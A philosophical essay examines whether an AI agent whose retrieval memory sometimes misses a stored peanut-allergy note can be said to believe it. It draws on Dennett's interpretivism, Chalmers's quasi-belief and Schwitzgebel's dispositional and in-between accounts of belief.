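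To explain the bookings while still treating the agent as rational, an interpreter could suppose that it believes all restaurants check their guests for allergies. If the agent denied this when asked, she would need to attribute another belief to explain the denial. Or she could suppose that it cares less about Mara's safety when booking. An engineer could test that by putting the allergy entry into the context window during a booking. If the agent then chose safely, a lack of concern would not explain the earlier failures. A much simpler explanation is that the agent searched for notes about theatres and Fridays, and the allergy entry was not close enough to that search to be returned. This is compatible with attributing the belief about Mara's allergy, since it only explains why the exceptions occur where they do. It also does not imply a malfunction, because a retriever that returns the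 eight closest entries may be working as its developers intended.

Some questions about the lapses may have no answer. In the scattered version, one interpreter could say that the agent believed the fact all year and sometimes failed to use it. Another could say that the belief disappeared on the missed errands and came back whenever anyone asked. The stipulation that beliefs need an origin counts against the second description, but without it the two would predict the same choices and answers. Dennett allows for deeper disagreement, imagining two interpretations of a woman called Ella that make different predictions on some important occasions but do equally well over the long run. He says no further fact makes one of them correct. Examining the causes of her behaviour more closely would mean giving up the intentional stance, and would not show which interpretation was right within it.

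For Mara's agent, the indeterminacy affects only how to describe the 20 errands. It doesn't support the view that the agent is simply ignorant, because that view predicts the agent's choices and answers much less accurately.

### Belief and opinion

Feng and colleagues found that agents can often report a fact and still fail to act on it. Dennett's distinction between belief and opinion, from his essay "How to Change Your Mind", might describe this. A belief, in his sense, guides behaviour and does not need words. An opinion is roughly a bet on the truth of a particular sentence, as he writes in a note to *True Believers*. *If you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes opinions as reflective personal commitments that people often form because someone has asked for one. Dennett says that forming an opinion is what we call making up our minds.

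A person can have a false theory of the world and still have many true everyday beliefs. Dennett gives the example of the ancient philosopher Democritus and supposes that his physics was entirely false. Democritus would still have had vast numbers of true beliefs about matters such as where he lived and what to look for in a pair of sandals. Most of these would have stayed the same if he had forgotten his theory.

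A stored entry seems to qualify as an opinion, because it is a sentence that the agent affirms when asked and can affirm while acting as though it were false. The distinction between opinion and belief works best in extreme cases, such as the memory systems in the macaron experiment, which were reliable on direct questions and almost useless on indirect requests. We could say that an agent with such a system has opinions that have hardly become beliefs.

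But an agent can store a sentence without being committed to its truth. The software saved Mara's remark because she made it, not because the agent had decided it was true. An agent may also store a claim that it has good reason to doubt. If the agent commits itself at all, it does so later, when the model has the entry in its context and tells someone that Mara cannot eat peanuts. While the entry is unretrieved, it is at most a record that enables the agent to state the same opinion again.

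"Opinion" also leaves out too much of what Mara's agent does. The agent acts on the entry in most errands, which someone who thought it had only an opinion would have no reason to expect. For the patterned version, it is fair to say that the agent has the opinion everywhere and the belief everywhere except in bookings, but this only restates the clause about bookings.

### Quasi-belief

David Chalmers has proposed a way to use the interpretivist test without deciding whether machines have beliefs. *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (DeVita, 2026) quotes his 2025 definition of interpretivism. Roughly, interpreting a system as a believer must make sense of what the system does and help to predict its further behaviour accurately in a wide range of cases. Under Chalmers's own position, quasi-interpretivism, passing this test shows only that a system has a quasi-belief, which may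 or may not be a genuine belief but can help explain behaviour in some of the same ways.

Someone who doubts that a scaffolded agent can believe anything can still ask whether Mara's agent quasi-believes that Mara cannot eat peanuts, and the evidence will be the same as before. The same difficulties also remain. The definition does not specify how wide the "wide range of cases" must be, or whether a complete failure on bookings matters more than 20 failures that follow no pattern. Chalmers deliberately leaves open whether the agent also has a real belief. An interpretivist like Dennett would say that there is nothing more to ask, while someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness would say that the main question remains.

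In another passage that DeVita quotes, Chalmers also argues that we need to know a system's attitude to a proposition as well as the proposition itself. The same content could be a goal, a belief, a probability estimate or a supposition. An agent might store "Mara cannot eat peanuts" as a fact about Mara, a line from a story she is writing, or a guess that it means to check. To tell which, an engineer would have to look at how the agent uses the entry, and perhaps at any labels attached to it.

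### Whether interpretivism attributes too much

If predictive success is all that belief requires, far too many things may count as believers. Dennett's example is a lectern. Someone could correctly predict that it will stay where it is by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett dismisses this attribution because it gives us no predictive power that we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its beliefs to fit. The peanut attribution does add predictive power, since without it Mara's sister would have no easy way of predicting what the agent will order.

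Thermostats are harder to dismiss. Dennett is willing to grant one about half a dozen very thin beliefs. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and with different attachments it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers give it a way to see when occupants are shivering, some geographical information, and the ability to buy its own fuel. With each addition, it suits fewer other jobs, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. Dennett sees no point at which real belief begins. Many readers will find this hard to accept, and he offers them no way to avoid it. But the thinness of a thermostat's beliefs makes this easier to accept, because nothing a thermostat does would lead anyone to attribute a belief about peanuts to it.

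In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case. He imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could take place within a set time, such as an hour. Their machine finds a conversation that starts the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but it only looks up prepared answers. Block concluded that intelligence depends on both how a system behaves and how it produces that behaviour. If he is right, belief plausibly depends on both too.

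An interpretivist can reply that nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only 1,000 sensible remarks were possible at each of 20 turns, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, sequences. Dennett similarly argues that small additions to what a system can do tend to increase its complexity enormously, so a finite brain must use compact, general principles. This is a good reason to expect that no real system that passes the test will be a giant table, but it does not show that Block's machine would lack beliefs if it existed. Dennett's definition seems to imply that the machine would have them, and an interpretivist must either accept this or add a condition about internal workings. Schwitzgebel's superficialism, which also ties belief to patterns at the surface rather than to mechanisms, is open to the same challenge.

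Mara's agent is not much like Block's machine, though, because it looks up one sentence and the model still has to infer that this sentence rules out the satay.

Writing about language models, DeVita argues that words like "believe" and "know" carry assumptions about the psychology and brains of living things, so people who apply them to AI systems will misunderstand what those systems are. In his view, saying that a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat may be useful but doesn't describe what is really happening. He also finds talk of quasi-beliefs empty, because AI systems might have rich states of their own that borrowed terms would miss. He would replace these terms with diagrams called cognitive graphs. In the one that corresponds to belief, a query goes to a base of information, and the system returns an answer with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.

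This argument will not persuade an interpretivist where it assumes that "belief" refers to a state of a living brain, because interpretivists deny that. The warning about misunderstanding is more serious. Someone who hears that the agent believes Mara cannot eat peanuts will expect it to remember this when it books a restaurant, as a friend would, and in the patterned version that expectation will be wrong. But an interpretivist can treat the mistake as evidence for the interpretation with the clause about bookings over the simple one.

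DeVita's graph would be less helpful here. It begins with a query about something in the information base and assumes that the system finds the relevant part, which Mara's agent fails to do when it goes wrong.

The objection is strongest for agents that can look up almost anything. An agent with a web browser can answer questions about and act on many facts that nobody has told it. If prediction is the only test of belief, the agent may seem to have believed those facts even before it looked them up.

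## How Schwitzgebel's dispositional account applies to a stored entry

Like Dennett, Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that someone can believe something without having a matching sentence in storage. On the dispositional account he published in *Noûs* in 2002, whether someone has a belief depends on how well their dispositions match those that people associate with it, not on what helps an observer make predictions.

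### Matching a stereotype

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under certain conditions. Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, because it would dissolve in water. Some traits consist of many dispositions. A hot-tempered person gets angry at small provocations, cools off slowly after a fight and gets frustrated quickly when thwarted. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. By "stereotype" he means only the properties that people tend to associate with something. A tiger can lack a stereotypical property, such as having four legs, and still be a tiger.

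Beliefs have stereotypes too. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. Besides these behavioural dispositions, he has cognitive ones, such as a readiness to conclude that there is beer in the house. He also has phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise if he opened the fridge and found no beer. Nobody could write out the whole list, but people can easily extend it to new situations. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, allows that scientists might construct the stereotype instead of taking it from everyday psychology.

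On Schwitzgebel's account, a person has a belief if she has all the dispositions in its stereotype and lacks it if she has none. Between these extremes, attributing the belief is more appropriate the more of the dispositions she has and the more central they are to the stereotype. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. She must match the stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects", and Schwitzgebel leaves it to whoever is attributing the belief to judge what is appropriate in the context.

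The entry "Mara cannot eat peanuts" is part of what gives the agent its dispositions, as the chemical structure of salt is part of what makes it soluble, but the entry is not itself a disposition. In a note, Schwitzgebel says he is willing to identify a belief with such an underlying state, but only if the state and the dispositions occur together in every situation the laws of nature allow. The entry alone doesn't meet that condition, because if the retriever broke, the agent would keep the entry but lose most of the dispositions.

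The entry's origin doesn't matter either, except where it affects what the agent would do. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs began from the fact that Mara had told her agent about peanuts, but on Schwitzgebel's account the agent would have the same belief if a developer had typed the note by hand.

### Why the surface is enough

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel presents his account as a form of superficialism. A superficialist about a property holds that readily observed facts entirely determine whether a thing has it. For a behaviourist about belief, those facts concern what an entity does and would do. Schwitzgebel's "surface" also includes conscious experience, and dispositions to form new beliefs and intentions, provided that these ultimately come down to behaviour and experience. He excludes brain states and low-level architecture.

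For Mara's agent, the surface includes its answers, orders and bookings, as well as what it would have done on errands nobody gave it. The files, the search index and the retrieval log lie beneath the surface. An engineer can learn a lot about the agent's dispositions from the log, but a superficialist treats the log only as evidence of them.

Schwitzgebel defends this view partly by appeal to intuition. In one example, an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees on our internet and recoils in horror. It would never buy a pair except as a joke, and it thinks less of anyone who wears them. Most of us, he suggests, would say it believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. In a second example, something with insides like ours has no tendency to avoid plaid dungarees, criticize them or think less of their wearers. We would say that it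 lacks the belief, whatever its architecture. A copy of Mara's agent that kept the peanut entry but never retrieved it would be much like this second creature. Both cases are extreme, however, and he accepts that intuitions diverge when something has only some of the dispositions. The examples therefore show that storage isn't enough for belief more clearly than they show how much retrieval would be enough.

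Schwitzgebel's pragmatic defence starts from the idea that we care what people believe because we want to know what they would do, feel and infer. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous and Jordan "schmelieves" it, meaning he has the same dispositions but a different architecture. We would want a word for what they share, and it would be more useful than either "believe" or "schmelieve" in these narrow senses. Schwitzgebel thinks this shared state is what we meant, or should have meant, by "belief". Similarly, someone who asks an agent to buy Mara a snack cares whether it will avoid peanuts, not whether it keeps the fact in a file or in its parameters.

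A developer cares about the difference because she would have to repair the two designs differently. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he grants that architecture matters where it supports the dispositions we care about. The designs would also behave differently in some circumstances. For example, filling the store with notes about theatres might make one agent forget about peanuts but leave the other unaffected. A superficialist can take that difference into account because it concerns what the agents would do.

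Critics such as Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account of belief should describe its underlying mechanisms. Schwitzgebel replies that the mechanisms of human belief belong to the science of humans, while a general account has to cover aliens and AI systems too. Psychologists can study extraversion scientifically without defining it by a mechanism in the brain. He adds that treating beliefs as stored items creates false puzzles, such as how many beliefs a person has. That puzzle may remain for agents, even though the entries in a store can be counted. Some entries may be duplicates, as in Khan and Lipizzi's test, and nobody would say that each copy was a separate belief.

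### Consciousness and belief*

Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience in the stereotype for similar reasons. If someone avoided and criticized plaid dungarees but felt a secret delight whenever she saw them, we would hesitate to say she found them hideous. We also want to know what our friends quietly think, not only how they will act.

Schwitzgebel's appeal to experience also helps him answer a standard objection to behaviourism. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. A behaviourist has trouble explaining why they count as believers. Schwitzgebel can say that they have the right experiences and thoughts, and that their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour.

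An entity with no experiences could therefore at best be an in-between believer, matching an important part of the stereotype and departing sharply from another. If Mara's agent isn't conscious, even a perfect retriever would not make it a full believer. Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and most of the public think AI systems are not yet meaningfully conscious. He expects this consensus to break down, perhaps soon, and thinks researchers will then disagree for a long time.

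Meanwhile, people will need some way to talk about what these systems are likely to do, so Schwitzgebel introduces belief* (pronounced "belief-star"), which is belief without any requirement of conscious experience. A system believes* something if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive dispositions that can be described as networks of behavioural ones. The term serves much the same purpose as Chalmers's "quasi-belief", but what a system believes* depends on its dispositions rather than on how best to interpret it.

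Asking what Mara's agent believes* sets aside the question of whether it is conscious. A lack of consciousness would affect all its beliefs equally. The missed retrievals are a separate problem because they affect only its belief about peanuts.

### The peanut case on the five conditions

Schwitzgebel lists five conditions under which a language model might believe* something. He wrote them with text in mind, but they also apply fairly easily to an agent's errands, because the model orders something or books a table by producing text, in the form of a tool call. He leaves the conditions deliberately imprecise and says that others could refine them or add more.

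A model that believes* something would consistently say so, or something similar, when asked directly. Mara's agent does this in both versions of the case because, by stipulation, it always answers correctly. Real agents can come close, as the best memory systems in the macaron experiment did.

The model would also frequently produce text that fits the entry's content when that content is relevant to something else it is writing. Mara's agent uses the entry on 80 of 100 errands, which most people would call frequent. The ten lucky choices don't count, because a superficialist considers what an agent would do as well as what it does. On those errands the agent was just as ready to choose a dish with peanuts.

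The patterned agent has the same overall rate but a rate of zero for bookings, and "frequently" leaves open which rate matters. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Schwitzgebel says that a believer has the dispositions "robustly, across a wide variety of situations". The scattered agent fits this description reasonably well, because there is no kind of errand on which it usually ignores the fact, but the patterned agent fits it only if we leave out bookings.

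The model would rarely deny the content, claim not to know it, or deny anything that plainly follows from it. Ordering satay for Mara suggests ignorance without stating it, so the result depends on what else the agent writes. Suppose a restaurant's booking form has a box for allergies and the agent, having missed the entry, types "none". This would happen only occasionally in the scattered version, but in the patterned version it could happen on every booking, and the agent would then regularly deny Mara's allergy to the people who most need to know about it.

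The model would also commonly draw consequences from what it believes*. If it believes* that Mara cannot eat peanuts and that satay sauce contains them, it should conclude that she cannot eat satay when this matters to what it is about to write. Mara's agent does so whenever it has the entry, since all 80 of those choices are safe. When the retriever misses the entry, the agent cannot draw the conclusion from it, so the misses count as failures here too. Schwitzgebel also allows the model to enter a state that makes it more likely to draw the conclusion later. For example, when Mara first mentions peanuts, the agent could save a second note, "Tell restaurants about Mara's peanut allergy when booking." A later search about restaurants would be much more likely to return this note, so the agent might avoid the patterned failures by drawing the consequence early.

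Finally, these dispositions would be relatively stable unless the model received new evidence against the content. Both versions meet this condition if the failure rate stays the same all year. The patterned agent is, if anything, steadier, because it uses the fact on every grocery order and never on a booking. A real agent might do worse if it became less reliable as its store grew, as Khan and Lipizzi's agents did, because its dispositions would then change without any new evidence about peanuts.

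| Condition for belief* | Scattered misses | Patterned misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent answers when asked | Met | Met |
| Frequent use when relevant | Met on 80% of errands of any kind | Met except on bookings, where never |
| Rare denial or claim of ignorance | Probably met | Doubtful if booking forms ask about allergies |
| Commonly drawing consequences | Met on 80% of errands of any kind | Met except on bookings, where never |
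| Stability without new evidence | Met if the miss rate stays the same | Met if the pattern stays the same |

Schwitzgebel doesn't weight the conditions or set a threshold. Still, the scattered agent satisfies all five well enough that it would be odd to deny that it believes* Mara cannot eat peanuts. The patterned agent is harder to judge because, although its overall record is just as good, it fails completely in one ordinary kind of situation.

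### Whether a missed retrieval is an excuse

In these scores, each miss counts as a failure by the agent, but people often fail to act on a belief for reasons that don't count against their having it. Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge and never offer it to guests because he is stingy. Schwitzgebel therefore says the dispositions in a stereotype hold only if all else is equal. Joe is disposed to say there is beer if he hears the question, understands the language, can speak and has not decided to lie. When one of these unstated conditions isn't met, his failure to say so is excused and doesn't count against the belief.

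Excuses come in degrees. If speaking would set off a bomb, Joe has a complete excuse for keeping quiet. If he tells a guest that there is no beer, and he isn't lying, confused about the question, or under outside pressure, he has no excuse, and we would conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there. Schwitzgebel places distraction and apparent failures of reasoning between these cases.

If a power cut took the agent's store offline for an hour, the agent would have a good excuse, much as Joe would if he blacked out for a moment. But in the peanut case the misses happen while everything is running. The retriever can't easily be treated as an outside obstacle that stopped an agent ready to use the fact, because it is as much a part of the scaffolded agent as the store is. If we count only the language model as the believer, the retriever is outside it, but so is the store, and the model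 alone has no lasting dispositions about Mara. For the excuse to work, the believer would have to include the store but not the retriever, and it is hard to see a reason for drawing the line there.

If we instead added "if the search returns the entry" to the list of unstated conditions, we would excuse far too much. Almost any legible entry would influence the agent if a search returned it, so the agent would count as believing* nearly everything in its store, including notes that no realistic task would bring up.

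When other entries crowd out the one about peanuts, the miss is most like distraction, which is only a partial excuse. Under a more general rule that Schwitzgebel considers, a failure is excusable if it is confined to particular circumstances and is not a sign of wider failure. If a gunman were forcing Joe to keep quiet about the beer, Joe would act like a believer again as soon as the gunman left. Mara's agent also acts like a believer again when it turns from bookings to groceries, but this doesn't excuse the patterned misses. Unlike being held at gunpoint, booking a table is an ordinary situation in which we would expect someone who knew about the allergy to act on it.

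Schwitzgebel doubts that the rule adds much. He thinks we have to judge how wide a range of circumstances the expected behaviour fails in, and how much those circumstances matter. Patterned misses cover a narrow range that matters a great deal, while scattered misses can occur anywhere, but each is isolated and doesn't make the next more likely. Both kinds of miss therefore count against the match, though scattered ones don't count for much.

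### How consistent language models are

Schwitzgebel judged that the language models of early 2025 did not generally meet his conditions. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, giving its atomic number as 27, then listed the elements correctly, with iron as 26, and changed its answer to cobalt. However, he thought models were probably stable enough to have belief* about widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

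His examples test what a model can produce from its parameters, whereas Mara's agent can read its answer from a note. The examples are also old. In the same month, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, reported that larger models more often passed checks on the consistency of their answers. There is now better evidence on whether models act in line with what they say.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single number could summarize what a model thinks about a question and predict its other responses. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 different prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and others asked for a decision,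 such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet at stated odds. From some of the responses they inferred a degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision their formula was

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and a and b are constants fitted for each prompt. When b is positive, the model becomes steadily more likely to say yes as z rises, so the formula leaves little room for a model that says one thing and does another.

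For the most capable models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often changed when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet instead of a probability threshold. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other responses. This is good evidence that what such models say when asked agrees with what they choose, the combination Schwitzgebel found lacking. However, each prompt contained all the information about the case, so the model never had to retrieve anything. The results support the assumption that Mara's agent will act sensibly once it has retrieved the entry, but they don't measure how often it will retrieve the entry.

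The evidence on stability under pressure is less favourable. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk 16 models out of five well-established claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model cannot verify its own training data, and exploited its earlier concessions, but offered no evidence against the claims. Every model eventually gave way, either by accepting the falsehood or by suspending judgment. The eight models from 2025 typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the eight tested in February 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, rejected the appeals to friendship and held out longer.

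Schwitzgebel cites work by Sokol and colleagues as a possible exception to what he says about Paris. One of their five claims was that Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain. A general argument for scepticism is not new evidence about Spain, so a model that gives way to it departs from his stability condition. But the researchers looked for at least one successful line of attack. They did not measure how often models gave way or try the same conversations on people. Their results show that a model's commitments can fail under determined pressure, but those commitments could still be "relatively" stable in ordinary use.

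A store changes the situation somewhat, because if someone argued Mara's agent into doubting the peanut allergy, the note would still be there for the next session unless the agent had edited it. If a dinner guest said Mara's doctor had cleared her to eat peanuts, the agent would have some new evidence, so becoming less certain would not be a failure of stability.

### What the attribution is for

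Schwitzgebel expects people to find it practically impossible not to talk about the beliefs of robots that share their surroundings. He imagines a nurse's assistant robot entering a room to give someone pills. It is useful to say that the robot knows where the pills are if it will go straight to the right drawer, and that it doesn't know where they are if it will have to search the room. If somebody moves the pills while the robot is away, we can explain why it goes to the old drawer by saying that it believes they are still there. A sophisticated robot would also tell others that the pills were in that drawer and, if it found the drawer empty, ask whether somebody had moved them.

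Schwitzgebel recommends attributing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose a robot stores the pill drawer's location as an entry, and its search returns the entry on scheduled rounds but not when a patient asks for a painkiller at night. A nurse planning the morning round can say that the robot knows where the pills are, but that description isn't good enough for deciding whether to leave the robot in charge overnight.

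The robot's condition doesn't change with the nurse, though. In the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel describes a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We can say that she believes it if we want to know how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we shouldn't if we want to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, and only the best description of it differs.

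As on Dennett's view, simply saying that Mara's agent believes the entry is good enough in the patterned version for buying snacks, but not for booking a restaurant. In the scattered version it is good enough for most purposes, but if a single peanut could kill Mara, she has reason to check every order.

Schwitzgebel predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk, and they will probably leave out the purpose too. Someone who has used Mara's agent only to buy groceries may tell her just that it "knows about the peanuts".

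## In-between belief and partly retrieved entries

If a person has only some of the dispositions in the stereotype for a belief, there may be no simple answer to whether she has the belief. In 2001, Schwitzgebel called this an in-between state of belief, in which it is not quite accurate to say either that she believes something or that she doesn't. He thinks such states are common.

One of Schwitzgebel's examples is Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school and readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. Yet she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. She would take back her agreement if she thought of that word, but she usually doesn't. As with the child who has learned about the Pilgrims, whether we should say Ellen believes the generalization depends on what we want to know.

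Ellen is confident of the rule in most situations and would confidently reject it in others, so she isn't uncertain about it. A man who is only fairly sure that there is beer in his fridge tends to show his doubt whenever the matter comes up, for instance by offering to check for a guest. Ellen hasn't suspended judgment either, because that involves considering a question and declining to take a side. Schwitzgebel holds that we could know everything there is to know about Ellen and still be unable to classify her as a believer or a non-believer.

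Mara's agent doesn't hedge either. But when Ellen departs from her belief, she has a counterexample in mind, whereas the agent has nothing about peanuts in its context.

### A half-forgotten name

The example in the 2001 paper that comes closest to a failed retrieval concerns Konstantin, who lived across the hall from Schwitzgebel in his first year at college. *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief* (Rowbottom 2007) recounts that Schwitzgebel once fully believed that Konstantin had a certain surname, and that at eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. In the years between, he will recall the name in some contexts and not in others. The belief has gone by the end, and Schwitzgebel finds it odd to suppose that it disappears at a particular moment. This counts against the view that the belief remains whole throughout those years and only becomes harder to reach.

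Schwitzgebel describes the same decline in his memory of an old telephone number. At first he could recite it easily. Later it took effort and sometimes wouldn't come, and by the time he was writing he needed a prompt. He expected that he might next only be able to recognize it among several choices, and that after ten years he might not know it at all. In the middle of this process, he could be completely confident of the number in one situation and unable to recall it in another.

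Rowbottom objects that a belief could end at a precise moment, when the memory becomes impossible to reach, even if the memory still exists. Suppose Mara's agent keeps adding entries to its store for ten years, and they gradually crowd the peanut entry out of the search results. The entry stops appearing when the agent books restaurants, then when it orders lunch, and finally even when it is asked "Can Mara eat peanuts?" An engineer could give the date on which the last of these searches failed. But if the belief ended on that date, the agent still had it the day before, when only a question that nearly repeated the entry could retrieve it. The way the agent handled Mara's food didn't change in any important way on that date.

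Rowbottom also points out that Schwitzgebel could have forgotten the name even in his first year, if he had been blind drunk. If forgetting in some contexts makes a belief in-between, then every belief is in-between. Schwitzgebel's allowance for excuses answers much of this objection, since drunkenness disrupts nearly everything a person does, and forgetting a surname while drunk shows little about that particular belief. Still, Rowbottom is right that variation between contexts isn't enough to make a belief in-between. The belief has to fail in contexts where we would ordinarily expect it to work, such as booking a restaurant in the case of Mara's agent.

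### Ben and the closed bridge

Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, a driver who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He immediately realizes that he must take another route. On each of the next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge anyway and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route goes past the cleaner's.

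Ben's trouble therefore goes beyond one wrong turn. Schwitzgebel suggests that as Ben sets off, even his driving may depend on small cues. He might take the correct turning if the car in front took it, and go straight on if it didn't.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give a simpler answer in cases like this. They identify belief with what guides our thoughtful responses, so on their view Ben believes the bridge is closed and heads towards it out of mere habit. Zimmerman argues that it would be inappropriate to call such a person ignorant or to try to persuade him with arguments. Schwitzgebel mostly agrees, but notes that we can remind Ben of the evidence he is neglecting, and that Ben can criticize himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. He also doubts that anyone can separate thoughtful responses from automatic ones as neatly as this view requires.

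Rowbottom has suggested that an in-between believer may have a degree of belief that changes sharply with context. Schwitzgebel replies that we also want to describe a person's attitude when the subject isn't on her mind, for example while she is mowing the lawn. We likewise want to describe the attitude of Mara's agent while it is renewing her library card. But Schwitzgebel admits that it is tempting to describe Ben as shifting. When Ben reads the email, all his dispositions may briefly fit full belief, so he may alternate between full belief and an in-between state.

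This fits the patterned version of the peanut case well. While the entry is in the context window, the agent is ready to use it for any task, including bookings. Once the entry leaves the window, the agent is again ready to use it for only some tasks. Its standing belief is the condition it returns to, so being fully ready for a few steps doesn't make that belief complete.

### Which human case each failure resembles

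In-between cases differ in whether anything has gone wrong. Some people love parties but dislike meeting strangers, and nobody thinks this in-between extraversion is a mistake. But if someone took the Earth to be the third planet from the Sun on some days and the fourth on others, something would have gone wrong. This contrast has troubled Schwitzgebel, because he thinks beliefs are much like personality traits. Part of his tentative answer is that beliefs are useful because they keep behaviour in line with the evidence, which a badly split belief fails to do. He accepts that some splits are harmless, as when a driver knows how to steer into her driveway but can't put it into words.

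By this standard, all the failures of Mara's agent are faults, since the entry is meant to keep the agent's errands in line with what Mara said. But some are stranger than others. Schwitzgebel thinks a departure from the stereotype generally looks more irrational the more easily the person could have corrected it by simple reflection.

Scattered misses are most like a half-forgotten name. Schwitzgebel may produce Konstantin's surname with confidence on one occasion and draw a blank on the next. Similarly, the agent either has the entry in view or has nothing. But human forgetting usually depends on how demanding the situation is, so a friend's hint can help, whereas the scattered misses aren't concentrated in the harder errands. A person who can't think of a name also usually realizes that there is a name to look for, while Mara's agent gets no sign that anything is missing.

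Schwitzgebel says that departures puzzle us least when they follow a familiar pattern, and that dispositions which varied widely with no pattern would, at the extreme, look like insanity. The scattered agent came closer than the other agent to meeting the conditions for belief*, but its lapses have no pattern. This need not make it the stranger of the two, because it fails on only one errand in five, and occasional lapses are familiar from absent-minded people. If it missed the entry half the time, still without any pattern, it would be harder to describe as merely forgetful.

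**Misses tied to one task** are more like Ben's. He could tell a colleague that the bridge is closed and then drive towards it, just as the patterned agent can answer a question about peanuts and then book a satay restaurant. But Ben is acting from an old habit, and the agent has no tendency to choose satay. Ben also notices his mistake every morning when he sees the bridge, while a restaurant will probably accept the booking without comment. His forgetfulness affects his timekeeping and chores, whereas the agent's affects only bookings. A moment's thought about the route would have corrected Ben, and an instruction to search for the diners' dietary needs before every booking might do the same for the agent.

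**An agent that answers correctly but doesn't act accordingly** can resemble either of two human cases, depending on the cause. Schwitzgebel says he can often recognize the surnames of people he knew at college, and answer correctly when someone suggests one, but can't produce them unprompted. The memory systems in the macaron experiment were similar, because a direct question supplied the words the search needed and an indirect request did not.

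An agent that has the entry in view and still doesn't use it is more like Schwitzgebel's Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than it should. She may know this about herself and try to change. A hint wouldn't help her, because she already has the relevant fact in mind. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, about one failure in six remained even after the researchers told the model the user's preference plainly, and these failures are the most like Juliet's. But Juliet has a bias against the view she defends, while a model that overlooks a pollen allergy need not have any tendency to favour pollen.

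Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that sincerely endorsing a claim is not enough to fully believe it, because belief also depends on how one behaves. On this view, an agent that answered every question about peanuts correctly but ignored peanuts on every errand would at best be an in-between believer.

### Two reasons for calling the agent in-between

Mara's agent may be in between believing and not believing because it has no experiences, which would affect all its beliefs, or because it misses some retrievals, which affects only some of them. Suppose the store also contains Mara's postcode, which the agent retrieves and uses correctly for every delivery. The comparison below applies Schwitzgebel's account to the postcode and to the patterned version of the peanut case.

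| | Mara's postcode | Mara's peanut restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, if the agent has the right experiences | Full | In-between |
| Belief, if the agent has no experiences | In-between | In-between |
| Belief*, which doesn't require experience | Full | In-between |

A better retriever could change every entry in the right-hand column except the middle one, so people who say that an AI system only half believes things should say which reason they mean. If a nurse hears that a robot is an in-between believer because it loses track of the pills at night, she has a reason to check on it. Hearing that it is one because it isn't conscious would not help her predict whether it will find the pills.

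### Whether "in-between" is an answer

Schwitzgebel accepts "in-between" as an answer to yes-or-no questions like Mara's, though someone may complain that it avoids the question. He even gives this kind of answer about himself. He says he values family over work, but he leaves for work early and comes home late. When he asks whether he has the attitude he should care about most, he concludes that the best answer is "kind of".

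Schwitzgebel thinks we should also say which dispositions the person has and which she lacks. Once we have done that, he holds, it is a mistake to ask what she really believes, as if the answer might be written somewhere inside her.

Mara's agent does have something like a chalkboard, since an engineer can open a file and read the sentence about her allergy. But the sentence is in the file on every errand, including those on which the agent ignores the allergy, so even a representationalist would need more than the file to decide whether the agent believes it.

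The reply is more convincing when someone has a decision to make. Schwitzgebel compares belief to the stability of his computer, which rarely crashes unless he has used the printer. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. If he had neither purpose in mind, he would describe when it tends to crash.

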